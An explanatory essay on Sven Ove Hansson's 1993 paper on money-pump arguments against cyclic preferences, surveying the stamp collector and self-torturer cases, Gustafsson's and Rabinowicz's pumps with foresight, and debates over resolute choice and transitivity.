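# Sven Ove Hansson's "Money-Pumps, Self-Torturers and the Demons of Real Life"

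## What is a money pump, and what is it supposed to prove?

The money-pump argument in decision theory, the study of rational choice, concerns people whose preferences run in a circle, who like A better than B, B better than C, and C better than A. A trader could lead such a person through a series of swaps, collecting small payments along the way, until the person holds A again and has less money than before. Many philosophers and economists have concluded that circular preferences are irrational. In "Money-Pumps, Self-Torturers and the Demons of Real Life", published in the *Australasian Journal of Philosophy* in 1993, the Swedish philosopher Sven Ove Hansson asked what one has to assume about the person, the offers and the trader to reach that conclusion.

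Money-pump arguments are among the main supports for expected utility theory, the standard account of rational choice under risk. Some writers on AI safety have also used them to predict how very capable AI systems will behave. Their fullest defence is Johan Gustafsson's *Money-Pump Arguments* (2022). Hansson supervised Gustafsson's doctorate, awarded in 2011, according to *CV for Sven Ove Hansson* (2016).

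### Preferences and their properties

A preference here is a comparison between two options. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* (2006), which Hansson co-wrote, defines strict preference and indifference using a single relation, "at least as good as", written ≽. If A ≽ B but not B ≽ A, the agent strictly prefers A to B, written A ≻ B. For example, someone who takes tea over coffee whenever both are on offer strictly prefers tea. If A ≽ B and B ≽ A, the agent is indifferent, written A ~ B, as most shoppers are between two identical tins of soup.

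Completeness is the requirement that for any two options the agent prefers one or is indifferent. People often fail to meet it, though it sounds harmless. The encyclopedia's example is someone who cannot say whether the destruction of the pyramids at Giza would be better or worse than the extinction of the giant panda. A practical test distinguishes this inability to compare from indifference. Suppose we make an apple slightly worse by charging a cent for it, which philosophers call a souring of the apple and write as A−. Someone who was indifferent between the apple and an orange will now take the orange, while someone who could not compare them still can't, because a cent doesn't resolve what made the comparison hard. Gustafsson treats this insensitivity to small sourings as the mark of a gap in someone's preferences.

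Transitivity means that if an agent ranks A at least as high as B, and B at least as high as C, then the agent ranks A at least as high as C. Someone who likes Rome at least as much as Paris, and Paris at least as much as Oslo, should like Rome at least as much as Oslo. The most obvious way to violate transitivity is to have cyclic preferences, which are strict preferences that run in a circle, such as A ≻ B ≻ C ≻ A. But preferences can violate transitivity without being cyclic. The encyclopedia describes a row of 1,000 cups of coffee, the first with no sugar and each later one with one grain more than the cup before. A drinker who cannot taste one grain is indifferent between each cup and the next, yet clearly prefers the first cup to the last. These preferences aren't cyclic, because only one of them is strict. The standard money pump works only against cyclic preferences, so defending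 transitivity in full takes a further argument, and Gustafsson's assumes completeness.

Completeness and transitivity belong to a set of four axioms from which expected utility theory follows, at least for gambles with finitely many outcomes:

- Completeness: the agent can rank any two options, ties allowed.
- Transitivity: an option that ranks at least as high as a second, which ranks at least as high as a third, also ranks at least as high as the third.
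- Independence: an agent who prefers X to Y also prefers a lottery that gives some chance of X to the same lottery with Y in X's place.
- Continuity: if the agent prefers X to Y and Y to Z, then some lottery between X and Z is better than Y and some other lottery between them is worse.

An agent whose preferences satisfy all four conditions behaves as if it had assigned every outcome a number, called its utility, and ranked its options by the probability-weighted average of those numbers. For an option with outcomes 1 to n, that average is p₁u₁ + p₂u₂ + … + pₙuₙ, where pᵢ is the probability of outcome i and uᵢ is its utility. Suppose a sunny picnic has utility 10, a rained-out picnic 0 and lunch indoors 6. The agent then prefers the picnic if the chance of sun is above 60 per cent. Gustafsson defends completeness, transitivity and independence with money pumps, but concedes that for continuity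 he has only something close to a money pump.

### How preferences come to run in a circle

Cyclic preferences can arise from ordinary tastes. Gustafsson imagines a coffee drinker choosing among cups with one, two and three lumps of sugar. The drinker cannot taste the difference between one lump and two, or between two and three, so in each case prefers the cup with less sugar, to limit sugar intake. But the drinker can taste the difference between one lump and three and, having a sweet tooth, prefers three. If A, B and C are the cups with one, two and three lumps, the drinker's preferences are A ≻ B ≻ C ≻ A.

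Each of these comparisons has a decent reason behind it. The person chooses by health when the difference in taste is too small to notice, and by taste when it is large enough. Rabinowicz makes a more general point in *Money Pump with Foresight*. People compare options two at a time and in several respects at once, which he calls "an excellent breeding ground for preference cycles". One of his examples is a lawn that lies across a shortcut. Every crossing saves time and does no visible harm, so one more always looks like an improvement, but after enough of them the grass is so damaged that the walkers would rather nobody had ever crossed. Another example uses three boxes of Christmas ornaments, each with a red, a green and a blue ball. The first box has a noticeably nicer red ball than the second, the second a nicer green ball than the third, and the third a nicer blue ball than the first,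 while every other difference in shade is too small to see. Rabinowicz remarks that people can have such cyclic preferences "without necessarily being ready for a psychiatric treatment".

Such cases show that people can have cyclic preferences. They leave open whether a fully rational agent could, since, as the Stanford Encyclopedia points out, the cycle may come from a dull palate or poor eyesight rather than from anything reason permits. Examining the comparisons one at a time will not settle the question, because none of them looks like a mistake on its own. If there is a fault, it lies in holding all three preferences together, and the money pump is an attempt to expose it.

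### The standard pump

In the encyclopedia's version, a stamp collector prefers stamp A to stamp B, B to C, and C to A. She is willing to pay 10 cents to exchange any stamp for one she likes better. She brings stamp A to a shop, where the dealer, whom philosophers call the exploiter, offers her C in exchange for A and 10 cents. She accepts. He then makes the same kind of offer with B, and then with A.

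| After | She holds | She has paid in total |
|---|---|---|
| Entering the shop | A | 0 cents |
| Swapping A for C | C | 10 cents |
| Swapping C for B | B | 20 cents |
| Swapping B for A | A | 30 cents |

She prefers each row of the table to the row above it. For example, she would rather have C and be down 10 cents than have A and have paid nothing. But in the last row she has A again, just as in the first, and is 30 cents poorer. The dealer can then repeat the cycle, and after three more swaps she would again have A and would have paid 60 cents in total.

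The example has seemed so damaging because the dealer tells no lies and applies no pressure, and the collector never changes her mind. According to the encyclopedia, it rests on two assumptions. The collector must be able to rank combinations of stamps and money, and at every stage, whatever she has already spent, the better stamp must be worth some sum above zero to her. The entry calls this way of combining preferences for stamps and for money "far from uncontroversial". If she preferred C to A but would not pay even a cent to swap, the pump would stop.

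Gustafsson addresses that difficulty with a principle that he credits to Hansson's 1993 paper. If an agent strictly prefers X to Y, then there is a soured version of X, called X−, that is worse than X but still better than Y. His own standard pump needs only one such souring. The agent swaps A for C and C for B at no charge, then pays a little to get from B back to A, which leaves it with A−. The size of the payment is irrelevant, and it need not be in money, since there is nothing irrational about losing money one does not care about. It matters only that the agent ends up with something it ranks below what it had at the start and could have kept by doing nothing.

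### Where the argument came from

The basic idea goes back to the Cambridge philosopher Frank Ramsey, who was writing about probability in the 1920s. Ramsey observed that a person whose behaviour broke certain laws of probability and preference would buy a bet that lost however events turned out. Such bets later became known as "Dutch books".

The idea first appears in connection with circular preferences in a story in *Outlines of a Formal Theory of Value, I* (1955) by Davidson, McKinsey and Suppes, who thanked Norman Dalkey of the RAND Corporation for the inspiration. A "cynical department head" offers Mr. S. a choice of three jobs: full professor at $5,000, associate professor at $5,500 or assistant professor at $6,000. Mr. S. prefers the more prestigious of any two neighbouring ranks because the difference in pay is small, but he prefers assistant professor to full professor because it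 pays $1,000 more. The department head notices the circle and lets him swap the assistant post for the associate one for a small payment. For another $25, Mr. S. becomes a full professor. He is about to leave, well satisfied, when the department head calls him back and says that he would surely rather be an assistant professor, and that this too can be arranged on one condition. The story breaks off before the condition is named, one trade short of returning Mr. S. to the bottom rank. In Gustafsson's retelling, the department head becomes a dean, the bribes are $20 each, and the victim goes all the way round and loses $60. The name "money pump" first appeared in a 1965 paper by Edwards, Lindman and Phillips.

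Scholars dispute whether the 1955 paper contains the modern argument. Levy (2014), in *Money Pumps, Diachronic and Synchronic*, credits it as the argument's first appearance. Gustafsson is less sure that the paper was meant to show a man paying for what he could have kept for free. He reads it as meant to illustrate a different problem, that Mr. S. will regret whatever he picks. Piper, in *The Money Pump Is Necessarily Diachronic*, questions whether Gustafsson's treatment is faithful to the historical text, and holds that a money pump has to unfold over time.

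Much of the text supports Gustafsson's reading. Just before the bribes begin, Davidson and colleagues define a rational choice as one that selects an option to which the agent prefers no other, and remark that Mr. S. has no such option. This argument against cyclic preferences does not need an exploiter, but Rabinowicz identifies a weakness in it. A preference between two options reflects which one deserves to be chosen when they are the only options, and it does not necessarily determine which deserves to be chosen from three. If each option beats one rival and loses to another by the same majority of considerations, all three may be equally worthy of choice. Rabinowicz calls a cycle benign when a rational choice from the whole set remains possible, and vicious when it does not. Mr. S.'s pairwise preferences alone do not determine whether he is stuck or free to take any of the jobs.

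### Exploitability and irrationality

The money pump is supposed to show that cyclic preferences are irrational, whether the cycles are benign or vicious. The argument rests on two claims, which Rabinowicz calls Exploitability and Irrationality. Exploitability says that an exploiter can bring an agent with cyclic preferences back to where it started, but with less money. Irrationality says that this vulnerability shows the preferences to be irrational. A critic can reject either claim without rejecting the other.

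The claim that the collector can be exploited seems secure only if she treats each offer as her last. *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice*, a textbook that presents the same pump with payments of a penny, says that the argument in this form has "a serious flaw". The philosopher Frederic Schick made the best-known objection in 1986, which is that a person who sees where the offers are leading can refuse one. Hansson's questions about the agent and the offers also bear on this claim.

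The case for Irrationality starts from the idea that preferences are meant to guide action. If a set of preferences leads someone to act in a plainly self-defeating way, that seems to count against the preferences themselves, even if each trade was sensible in light of them. But a rational person can also lose money to a trader who knows something they don't. Gustafsson therefore requires more of a money-pump argument than the stamp dealer example provides. The argument must describe a possible situation in which an otherwise rational agent pays for something it could have kept for free, despite knowing in advance every offer that was coming.

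This condition makes the argument harder to make, because an agent who knows enough for the loss to show irrationality also knows enough to avoid it. For some years many philosophers, including Rabinowicz, thought this defeated the money-pump argument. In 1997 he found a sequence of offers that works even on an agent who looks ahead, and he dropped his objection to Exploitability. But he still doubted Irrationality, and concluded that if cyclic preferences are irrational, someone will have to show it another way.

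## What does Hansson object to, and what does the self-torturer add?

The stamp collector who pays 30 cents to get her own stamp back comes from Hansson's 1993 paper, according to an earlier edition of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry. Her story assumes that she will pay for what she prefers and that her preferences will stay the same while the dealer keeps producing stamps. Both assumptions also come up in the paper. Mongin (2018) reports that Hansson also objected to the philosopher George Schumm's attempt to extend the money pump to preferences that violate transitivity without forming a cycle.

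### Stamps and money

A collector can prefer stamp C to stamp A without any idea of what the difference is worth in money, but the dealer needs her to have one. In the encyclopedia entry, ⟨X, V⟩ stands for owning stamp X after paying the dealer V cents, so her first trade takes her from ⟨A, 0⟩ to ⟨C, 10⟩. She will make it only if she prefers ⟨C, 10⟩ to ⟨A, 0⟩, which doesn't follow from her preferring C to A. The entry uses its two assumptions to get from the preference between stamps to the preference between states.

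Suppose she can't rank packages of stamps and money, which the first requires her to do, perhaps because she inherited the collection and doesn't know how to compare stamps with money. She would still swap A for C if the dealer charged nothing, since the packages would then differ only in the stamp. She would also swap C for B and B for A for free, and he could repeat the cycle indefinitely. But once he asks for 10 cents, her preferences don't require her to accept, so he has no reliable way to make money from her.

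The second is that each swap she prefers is worth some payment to her, whatever she has already paid. The earlier edition left out that last condition, which matters. She might pay 10 cents for C and another 10 for B but, having spent 20 cents, would rather keep B than pay one more cent for A. The pump then stops at ⟨B, 20⟩. She is out of pocket and holds a stamp she likes less than the one she brought in. But she hasn't paid to get her own stamp back, which is what made her look foolish, and the dealer can't begin a second round.

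The assumption doesn't guarantee that the dealer will make much money. If each payment were half the one before, she would pay 10, 5 and 2.5 cents in the first round, and he would never collect more than 20 cents in total, however long they went on. Gustafsson wouldn't count that as a defence, because he treats the size of the loss as irrelevant.

When Gustafsson sets out the standard pump, he charges the collector only once, at the last swap. He still relies on a principle he cites from p. 478 of Hansson's paper, that someone who strictly prefers one thing to another would still prefer it with some small loss attached. Without this principle, the collector could escape by preferring never to pay. Gustafsson sees a difficulty with people who care only about things that come in steps, such as whole cents. If such a person prefers A to B by less than a cent's worth, no coin is small enough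 to charge her. Gustafsson suggests charging her a chance of a payment instead, such as a one in a hundred chance of losing a cent. The exploiter then profits only some of the time but still risks nothing.

This repair doesn't cover a collector who puts money first and uses the look of the stamps only to break ties. At equal prices she prefers A to B, but she would not pay anything for A or accept any chance of having to pay, however small. The exploiter would have to find something else she would give up, such as a little of the stamp's condition. If there is no such thing, Gustafsson's principle makes her irrational whether her preferences among the stamps are cyclic or transitive.

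### Rare offers and second thoughts

Even a collector who meets both assumptions will lose money only to a dealer who knows her preferences, stocks all three stamps and offers them in the right order. If he offered her B while she held A, she would refuse. Most sellers know little about what a customer likes and don't plan their offers around it, so a person could have cyclic preferences for a lifetime without being offered the full series of trades. Gustafsson discusses a version of this objection by the philosopher Richard Pettigrew, and thinks the rarity of such offers is irrelevant.

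Hansson raised a different difficulty on p. 484, as did Paul Anand and Robert Nozick in the same year. Agents must be free to revise their preferences, and Hansson suggested that new options lead them to do so. In the encyclopedia's story, the dealer shows the collector stamp B only after she has paid 10 cents to swap A for C. When she sees all three together, she may notice something she had missed and decide that she likes C best. She then turns down B and goes home content with C.

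Gustafsson agrees that changing one's mind is not irrational, but the money pump is an argument against the preferences the agent had before she did so. If she has to give up her cyclic preferences to escape the dealer, he says, the argument has succeeded. He also assumes that she knows every offer in advance, so no option that comes out of the drawer is new to her.

This seems right about someone who drops a preference for fear of being exploited. It is less clearly right about the collector in the shop, who changed her mind because she had more to compare, and who may never have held all three preferences at once. She preferred C to A when those were the only stamps in view and formed her opinion of B later. A dealer who made money from her would be combining preferences from different moments, and his profit wouldn't show that she was at fault at any of those moments. Gustafsson can set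 her aside because his argument concerns an agent that sees all the offers at the start and keeps the same preferences throughout. But such an agent is very different from the collector, and it can foresee the standard pump.

Hansson later built a formal theory of how preferences change and included it in *The Structure of Values and Norms* (2001). As Gruene (2004) explains in a review of the book, a change begins when the agent alters a comparison, drops one, gains an option or loses one. The agent then adjusts the rest of the ranking as little as possible to make it consistent again. On this model, revising one's preferences when B comes out of the drawer is an ordinary adjustment that anyone with a ranking has to make when an option is added.

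### The self-torturer

The self-torturer in Hansson's title comes from the American philosopher Warren Quinn. In *The puzzle of the self-torturer* (1990), Quinn imagined a man who wears a medical device that passes an electric current through his body. It has 1,001 settings, from 0 (off) to 1,000. Each week he may leave the dial where it is or move it up by one, but he may never turn it back. Each step up earns him $10,000. If he takes them all, he will have $10 million but be in such pain that he would gladly give up the whole fortune to return to 0.

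It is hard to find the step where he goes wrong. White (2017) points out that at each new setting the man feels no worse than at the one before, and has another $10,000 to spend. White also thinks such tiny increases could add up to so much suffering. The device will hurt him constantly for the rest of his life, so even a pain that isn't particularly intense at any given moment could ruin his life.

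The encyclopedia entry presents the case as similar to the thousand cups of coffee. The coffee drinker is indifferent between neighbouring cups, but the self-torturer strictly prefers each setting to the one below it because of the $10,000. He prefers 1 to 0, 2 to 1 and so on up to 1000, but he also prefers 0 to 1000, so his 1,001 strict preferences form a circle.

| | Stamp collector | Self-torturer |
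|---|---|---|
| Who makes the offers | A dealer who takes advantage of her preferences | Whoever runs the device, on terms fixed at the start |
| Who gains money | The dealer | The self-torturer, $10,000 a step |
| Where it ends | At the stamp she came with, with less money | At setting 1000, with $10 million |
| Can the agent go back? | Yes, for a price | No |

The self-torturer isn't a money pump as Quinn describes him, because nobody takes money from him and he never gets back to where he began. A small change to the rules would make him one. He would give up all $10 million to return to 0, and by the principle on p. 478 he should be willing to add some further sum, perhaps a dollar. The owner of the device could let him climb to 1000, then charge him $10,000,001 to return to 0, leaving him where he started but a dollar poorer.

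Even without that change, the case bears on the complaint that such offers are rare. The stamp collector is harmed only if someone sets out to exploit her, whereas the self-torturer is harmed by a series of generous offers, which are fairly common. Quinn compared him to people who like eating but also care about their looks. Each extra bite gives them pleasure and makes no visible difference, but a great many bites together change how they look.

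In the encyclopedia, Hansson and his co-author draw the same limited conclusion from this case as from the coffee and the Christmas ornaments, and leave open whether an ideally rational agent could have such preferences. Quinn went further. He thought the self-torturer could keep his preferences, but should pick an acceptable stopping point at the outset and stop there, even though he would prefer to take one more step when that week comes. Philosophers call keeping to a plan in this way resolute choice. It conflicts with the usual view that a rational agent doesn't pass up something he would prefer, all things considered.

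If Quinn is right, a person can keep cyclic preferences and avoid their bad results through discipline. But the self-torturer still has to choose where to stop, and the comparisons that tempt him each week also apply when he makes that choice. If he settles on setting 200, he already prefers 201. He needs another way to decide, such as considering only every hundredth setting, where the differences in pain are large enough to feel.

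Voorhoeve and Binmore (2005), in *Transitivity, the Sorites Paradox, and Similarity-Based Decision-Making*, defend transitivity against two versions of the story. In the first, no step makes a perceptible difference. They argue that this is contradictory, because if 1 felt exactly like 0, and 2 exactly like 1, and so on, then 1000 would feel exactly like 0. In the second, a step may hurt a little more, but too little to outweigh $10,000. They argue that the man treats neighbouring settings as similar enough to ignore the difference in pain, and so chooses by the money alone. They think a rational person who sees the result of this habit will revise the preferences.

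A defender of Quinn could reply that neighbouring settings needn't feel exactly alike, so long as the man can't tell them apart. But he may be able to tell them apart indirectly, by comparing each with a third setting. Gustafsson gives the example of coffee with one, two and three lumps of sugar. The one-lump and two-lump cups taste the same side by side, but only the one-lump cup tastes different from the three-lump cup, and that is a noticeable difference between the first two. Settings 500 and 501 might differ in the same way if the man could tell 501 from 480 but not 500 from 480.

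There is also an arithmetical argument for revising the man's preferences. His wish to return to 0 suggests that, for him, the pain of all 1,000 steps outweighs $10 million. That averages more than $10,000 a step, so at least one step must be a bad bargain. The calculation assumes that the pain of each step has a fixed dollar value and that these values add up. Anyone who thinks his preferences don't need revising will deny this, because fixed values can't produce circular preferences.

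Sergio Tenenbaum and Diana Raffman, in *Vague Projects and the Puzzle of the Self-Torturer* (2012), accepted the self-torturer's preferences, as Quinn had, but did not require him to stop at one particular setting. On their view, he also has a vague project, such as living a life fairly free of pain. No single step ruins the project, so there are many settings at which he may either stop or go on. He is irrational if he keeps going until the project has failed.

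### Preferences as guides to choice

Three years after the money-pump paper, in *Decision theoretic foundations for axioms of rational preference*, Hansson (1996) derived rules for rational preference from two principles that do not involve an exploiter. The first is that the logic of preference should come from the cases in which people use their preferences to choose. The second is that people should avoid excessive effort in comparing options. A review of *The Structure of Values and Norms* in *Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews* explains the idea with a shopper who faces ten brands of ketchup, has tried three, and buys the favourite of those. Comparing every pair of brands would take 45 comparisons, and a slightly better ketchup is unlikely to be worth the effort. The shopper's preferences are incomplete but good enough for choosing a ketchup.

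Someone choosing once among A, B and C only needs to know that they prefer A to the other two. As Gruene notes, ranking B against C becomes useful if A might be unavailable next time. Hansson shows that preferences must be complete and transitive if the same preferences are to guide choice whichever options are removed.

The rough argument is that any two brands might be the last two on the shelf, so the shopper needs a ranking of every pair, which is completeness. If the last three brands form a cycle, the shopper will prefer another brand on the shelf to whichever one they pick, so cyclic preferences can't guide the choice either. Full transitivity needs a further assumption, because people like the coffee drinker who is indifferent between neighbouring cups can have intransitive preferences without a cycle. Suppose that preferences can guide a choice only if they divide the options into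 a top group, all equally good, and the rest, all worse than everything in that group. If A ~ B, B ~ C and A ≻ C, no such division exists. A must be in the top group, so B must be too because it is as good as A, and so must C because it is as good as B, but C is worse than A.

This approach gives an objection to cyclic preferences that doesn't depend on a series of trades. It also allows for Rabinowicz's point that a preference between two options need not settle what to choose from three. Hansson distinguishes pairwise preferences, which only compare two options, from preferences that guide a choice among several. According to Gruene, he requires only that pairwise preferences rank every option at least as good as itself. Cyclic pairwise preferences become a problem when someone has to use them to choose from the whole set. The self-torturer has two options each week, and he can use his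 preferences to choose between them without hesitation. He can't use them to choose which of the 1,001 settings to end up at, because for each setting there is another he prefers. Quinn wants him to make that choice before he starts.

The encyclopedia entry accepts this way of defending transitivity "only under certain restrictions, if at all". People have real preferences about how a lottery will turn out, although they can't choose the outcome. Indifference doesn't guide choice either, and nobody thinks it irrational to be indifferent between two things. The *Notre Dame* reviewer questions the starting point. On the standard "revealed-preference" theory, if a shopper would like brand D better than brand C after trying it, she already prefers D without knowing it. Preferences could then have been complete all along, and the costs would come from finding out what they are.

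Gruene also worries about a regress. The agent has to decide how many future choices are worth preparing for, by ranking the trouble of making more comparisons against the advantage of being ready for more situations. If that ranking must be rational too, it seems to need a justification of the same kind, and so on without end. Gruene concludes that the justification has to stay informal, and that our intuitions about what is advantageous may be as vague as the intuitions about rationality we started with.

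## Does the argument need a realistic exploiter?

Hansson's own defense of transitivity doesn't use an exploiter. Defenders of the money pump keep the exploiter but deny that he has to be realistic. Levy quotes the philosopher David Lewis, who said of the related Dutch book argument that "there aren't so many sneaky Dutchmen around", and that anyone who saw one coming could refuse to deal with him. Lewis saw accepting the losing bets as only a symptom of holding two contradictory opinions about what the same bet is worth, which is irrational even if no bookmaker ever offers those bets.

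Gustafsson turns this thought into the principle that preferences are irrational in every situation if they would force an agent to act irrationally in some possible situation. Otherwise rationality would be partly a matter of luck, since two people with the same cyclic preferences could differ in how rational they were merely because one of them had met a clever dealer. The argument doesn't depend on how likely such a situation is. Derek Parfit objected that cyclic preferences might also do good, and Gustafsson replies that this is irrelevant because he never claimed that they usually do harm.

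### A single choice

In 2013 Gustafsson went further and dropped the trades too. In the version Levy describes, Mr. S., the job candidate from the 1955 story, chooses once from all three professorships and regrets whichever he takes. Foreseeing the department head's offers would not help him, because there are no later offers to refuse. On this view, the trades only illustrated the real fault, which is that his preferences don't determine a choice.

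Levy answered in 2014 that the old objections come back in a new form. Like Rabinowicz, he doubts that preferences between pairs of options have to settle a choice among three. Forcing Mr. S. to choose doesn't guarantee that he will wish he had chosen something else. In an example Levy borrows from John Broome, Maurice prefers visiting Rome to mountaineering, mountaineering to staying at home, and staying at home to visiting Rome. He prefers mountaineering to staying at home because staying at home would look cowardly when he could go mountaineering. Offered all three, he can happily go to Rome, which looks cultured rather than cowardly. So the three-way choice is a trap only for people whose pairwise preferences carry over to it, which Levy thinks is rare. Even they could avoid it by choosing differently, such as at random.

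One could reply that Maurice's preferences aren't cyclic, since refusing a climb to stay at home is a different option from refusing Rome to stay at home. Levy therefore turns to people who see no difference worth caring about between two such versions of an option. He thinks even they may regard the option differently when both alternatives are available. This step is less convincing than the example of Maurice, because if it doesn't matter which alternative a person turned down, it is hard to see why turning down both should matter.

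Piper makes a more basic objection in *The Money Pump Is Necessarily Diachronic*. If preferences are whatever people's choices reveal, a single choice can reveal only that Mr. S. prefers the job he takes to the others. Gustafsson can avoid this objection because he defines a preference as a disposition to rank two options in a certain way if one compared them, and Mr. S. can have such dispositions before he chooses anything.

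Gustafsson nevertheless goes back to trades in a 2022 book. Suppose someone may take any whole number of dollars, with no upper limit. Whatever they take, they would have preferred more, but there is nothing wrong with their preferences. Ending up with less than one could have had is therefore not always a sign of irrationality, and Gustafsson thinks that exploitation is a separate worry. A series of trades also avoids Levy's objection, because the agent chooses between only two things at a time. But the series has to work on an agent that knows about it in advance.

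### Looking ahead

The standard money pump doesn't need a realistic exploiter. In it, an agent with the preferences A ≻ B ≻ C ≻ A can swap A for C, then C for B, and finally B for A−, which is A minus some money. An agent that uses backward induction sees that it would accept the last offer. Accepting the second offer would therefore leave it with A−, so it would refuse and keep C, which it prefers. The first offer is then a choice between A and C, so the agent swaps A for C, refuses the second offer and loses no money.

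Rabinowicz's 1997 pump avoids this with a persistent exploiter, who repeats a refused offer in the next round. There are still three rounds, but a refusal no longer ends the series. In the last round the agent accepts whichever swap it is offered, since no more offers will follow. Reasoning backwards, it expects to accept in the second round too. Refusing in the first round would therefore leave it one swap behind, with B instead of A−. It prefers A−, so it accepts all three offers and pays.

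This reasoning depends on what the agent believes about itself. If accepting the first offer is rational, an agent that refuses has made a mistake. Backward induction requires it to predict its later choices as if it had not, although someone who has made one mistake has some reason to expect another. Such doubts can stop the pump. Suppose the agent thinks it would make a mistake after accepting the first offer and end up with C, but would get B by refusing. Then it should refuse. Accepting would itself be a mistake, so the agent can consistently expect to make another one afterwards.

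In *A Deluxe Money Pump*, Dougherty tried to avoid such predictions. His agent starts with one unit each of A, B and C. The exploiter offers the agent a unit of C for its unit of A, then a unit of B for a unit of C, and then a unit of A for a unit of B and a small payment. The agent prefers to make each swap whether or not it makes the others, and if it makes all three it has what it started with, minus the payment. In *A Simpler, More Compelling Money Pump with Foresight*, Gustafsson and Rabinowicz (2020) point out that this pump works only for goods that come in units, and only if the agent's preferences don't depend on how many units it already has. A collector may have no use for a second copy of a stamp, and Mr. S. can't hold two professorships at once.

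### The Upfront Money Pump

Their own solution is to reverse the order of the offers and end the series as soon as the agent accepts one. Suppose the stamp collector arrives with A. The dealer first offers to let her leave with A for a cent, which would give her A−. If she refuses, he offers her B for A, and if she refuses again, C for A.

| Offer | If she accepts, she gets | If she refuses, she ends up with | She prefers |
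|---|---|---|---|
| First | A− | B | A− |
| Second | B | C | B |
| Third | C | A | C |

The reasoning starts in the bottom row. At the third offer she would take C, because she prefers it to A. Refusing B at the second offer would therefore leave her with C, and she prefers B, so she would take B. Refusing to pay at the first offer would then leave her with B, and she would rather pay a cent to keep A. So she pays, although she could have kept A for nothing by turning down all three offers.

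Each choice that backward induction recommends here ends the series, so she never has to predict what she would do after a mistake. Gustafsson and Rabinowicz need only assume that an agent who has made no irrational choice so far will go on choosing rationally and will trust herself to do so. They argue by contradiction. Suppose it is rational for her to refuse to pay the cent. She then reaches the second offer without having made a mistake. If it were rational to refuse that offer too, she would expect to take C at the third. But she prefers B to C, so refusing the second offer would be irrational, and she would take B. Refusing to pay the cent therefore leads to B, which she likes less than A−, so that refusal was irrational too.

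The same proof fails against the persistent exploiter. An agent that accepts this exploiter's first offer still has choices to make, and if accepting was a mistake, the assumptions don't determine what it would choose.

The loss can also be large. In another version, the first offer is to keep A for $1,000,000.02. Each time the agent refuses, it is offered the next option in the cycle (B, then C, then A again) for a cent less, ending with C for one cent and finally A for free. Suppose that for each pair of neighbours in the cycle, the agent would pay a cent more for the one it prefers, whatever the price of the other. Then the same reasoning applies at every step, and the agent pays over $1,000,000 for what it already had. No real dealer would make the roughly 100 million offers this requires, but the series only has to be possible.

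One might defend the collector's payment by saying that keeping A for free was never a real option, since she knew she would swap it later. Gustafsson agrees that paying is sensible given her preferences. He criticises the preferences themselves, which are why she can't rely on herself to keep A.

### Sticking to a plan

The collector would keep both the stamp and the cent if she decided at the start to refuse every offer and then did so. This is resolute choice, which Quinn recommended to the self-torturer and the philosopher Edward McClennen defended more generally. At the third offer she keeps A because that was her plan, although she would otherwise take C. She rejects what Gustafsson calls decision-tree separability, the principle that only the outcomes an agent can still reach matter to the agent's choice. Backward induction relies on this principle.

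Gustafsson argues that resolute choice looks less attractive when we ask how the collector manages it. If she still prefers C at the third offer, all things considered, she is acting against her own preference. She made the plan because keeping A for free was better than paying for it, but by the third offer she is no longer in danger of paying. If making the plan changed her preferences and she now likes A best, she has given up the cycle, which he counts as a success for the argument. She might instead make herself unable to accept the offer, as Odysseus did by having his crew tie him to the mast. But the original series of offers didn't include that option, and a modified series could include it at a price high enough to put her off.

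She could also say that she cares about keeping to her plans, or about not being a money pump. Keeping A as planned is then a different outcome from simply having A, and she may prefer it to breaking the plan for C. Gustafsson replies that it is irrational to care about either for its own sake, because having made a plan is no reason to follow it, and what she could have had earlier is a sunk cost.

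Gustafsson does let the past matter in other cases. In an example from the economist Mark Machina, a mother has one treat and two children, and doesn't mind which child gets it. She tosses a coin, and afterwards prefers to give the treat to the winner. Gustafsson accepts this because sharing fairly is a different outcome from sharing unfairly. His case against resolute choice therefore depends on the claim that it is rational to care about fairness but not about keeping one's resolutions. He acknowledges that such restrictions on what it is rational to care about go beyond a purely formal theory of choice, and someone who values steadfastness for its own sake has little reason to accept this one.

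### Whether the loss proves anything

Rabinowicz thought resolute choice could protect an agent whose cycle is benign, but didn't think rationality required it. Self-control over time is a useful ability that people have to different degrees, and someone who lacks it can still choose rationally on each occasion. He therefore doubted that a loss spread over several choices proves anyone irrational. He compared such an agent to a married couple who share their belongings. The wife prefers B to A and A to C, while the husband prefers C to B. A trader gets the wife to swap A for B, the husband to swap B for C, and the wife to swap C for A, taking a small payment each time. The couple lose money although neither of them has cyclic preferences.

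The comparison is imperfect because the couple disagree, whereas the collector has the same preferences at every offer. Gustafsson makes this point against a similar defence by Brian Hedden, which relied on the Prisoner's Dilemma, a game in which two rational players who want different things both do worse than if they had cooperated. Since the collector's preferences stay the same and she knows what she chose before, one would expect her to be able to avoid a pointless loss.

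Rabinowicz also thought we should judge an attitude by its grounds as well as its results. Suppose someone expects to be brainwashed into being too sceptical about some claim. They have good reason to distrust their future opinion of it, but this distrust lets a persistent bookmaker sell them bets that lose whatever happens. If a well-founded opinion can be exploitable, perhaps a well-founded preference can be too. But the collector, unlike the person expecting to be brainwashed, foresees no fault in her later judgement. When Gustafsson and Rabinowicz presented the Upfront Money Pump in 2020, they left open whether vulnerability to it shows that cyclic preferences are irrational.

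Thoma's *Advice for the Steady* (2017) argues that the core requirements of decision theory can be justified only to agents who want their dispositions to choose to be stable over time and across contexts. In a later version of the argument, she distinguishes two standards for an agent: doing well given the options it has now, and doing well given the options it had at the start. Gustafsson replies that he can use both standards because they never conflict for an agent that satisfies expected utility theory. His reply shows that an agent can meet both standards, but not that every rational agent must.

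### Intransitive preferences without a cycle

Even if these replies succeed, the Upfront Money Pump works only on cycles of strict preferences, and the drinker with the thousand cups of coffee has no such cycle. Suppose she is indifferent between cups A and B and between B and C, but prefers A, which has the least sugar, to C.

The exploiter can try to break the ties with small bonuses. He offers her B and a cent for A, then C and another cent for B. Then he charges her five cents to swap C for A, which she will pay if she prefers A to C by more than that. She ends up with A again, three cents poorer. Gustafsson derives a cycle in much the same way, by making some of the options slightly worse.

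Both methods assume that any small difference in money breaks a tie. But someone might be indifferent between a free trip to Austin and a free trip to Boston, and remain indifferent when the Boston trip costs a dollar. Gustafsson recognises that ruling this out in advance assumes part of what the argument is meant to prove. He suggests treating this kind of indifference as a gap in the person's preferences, and he has a separate money pump against such gaps.

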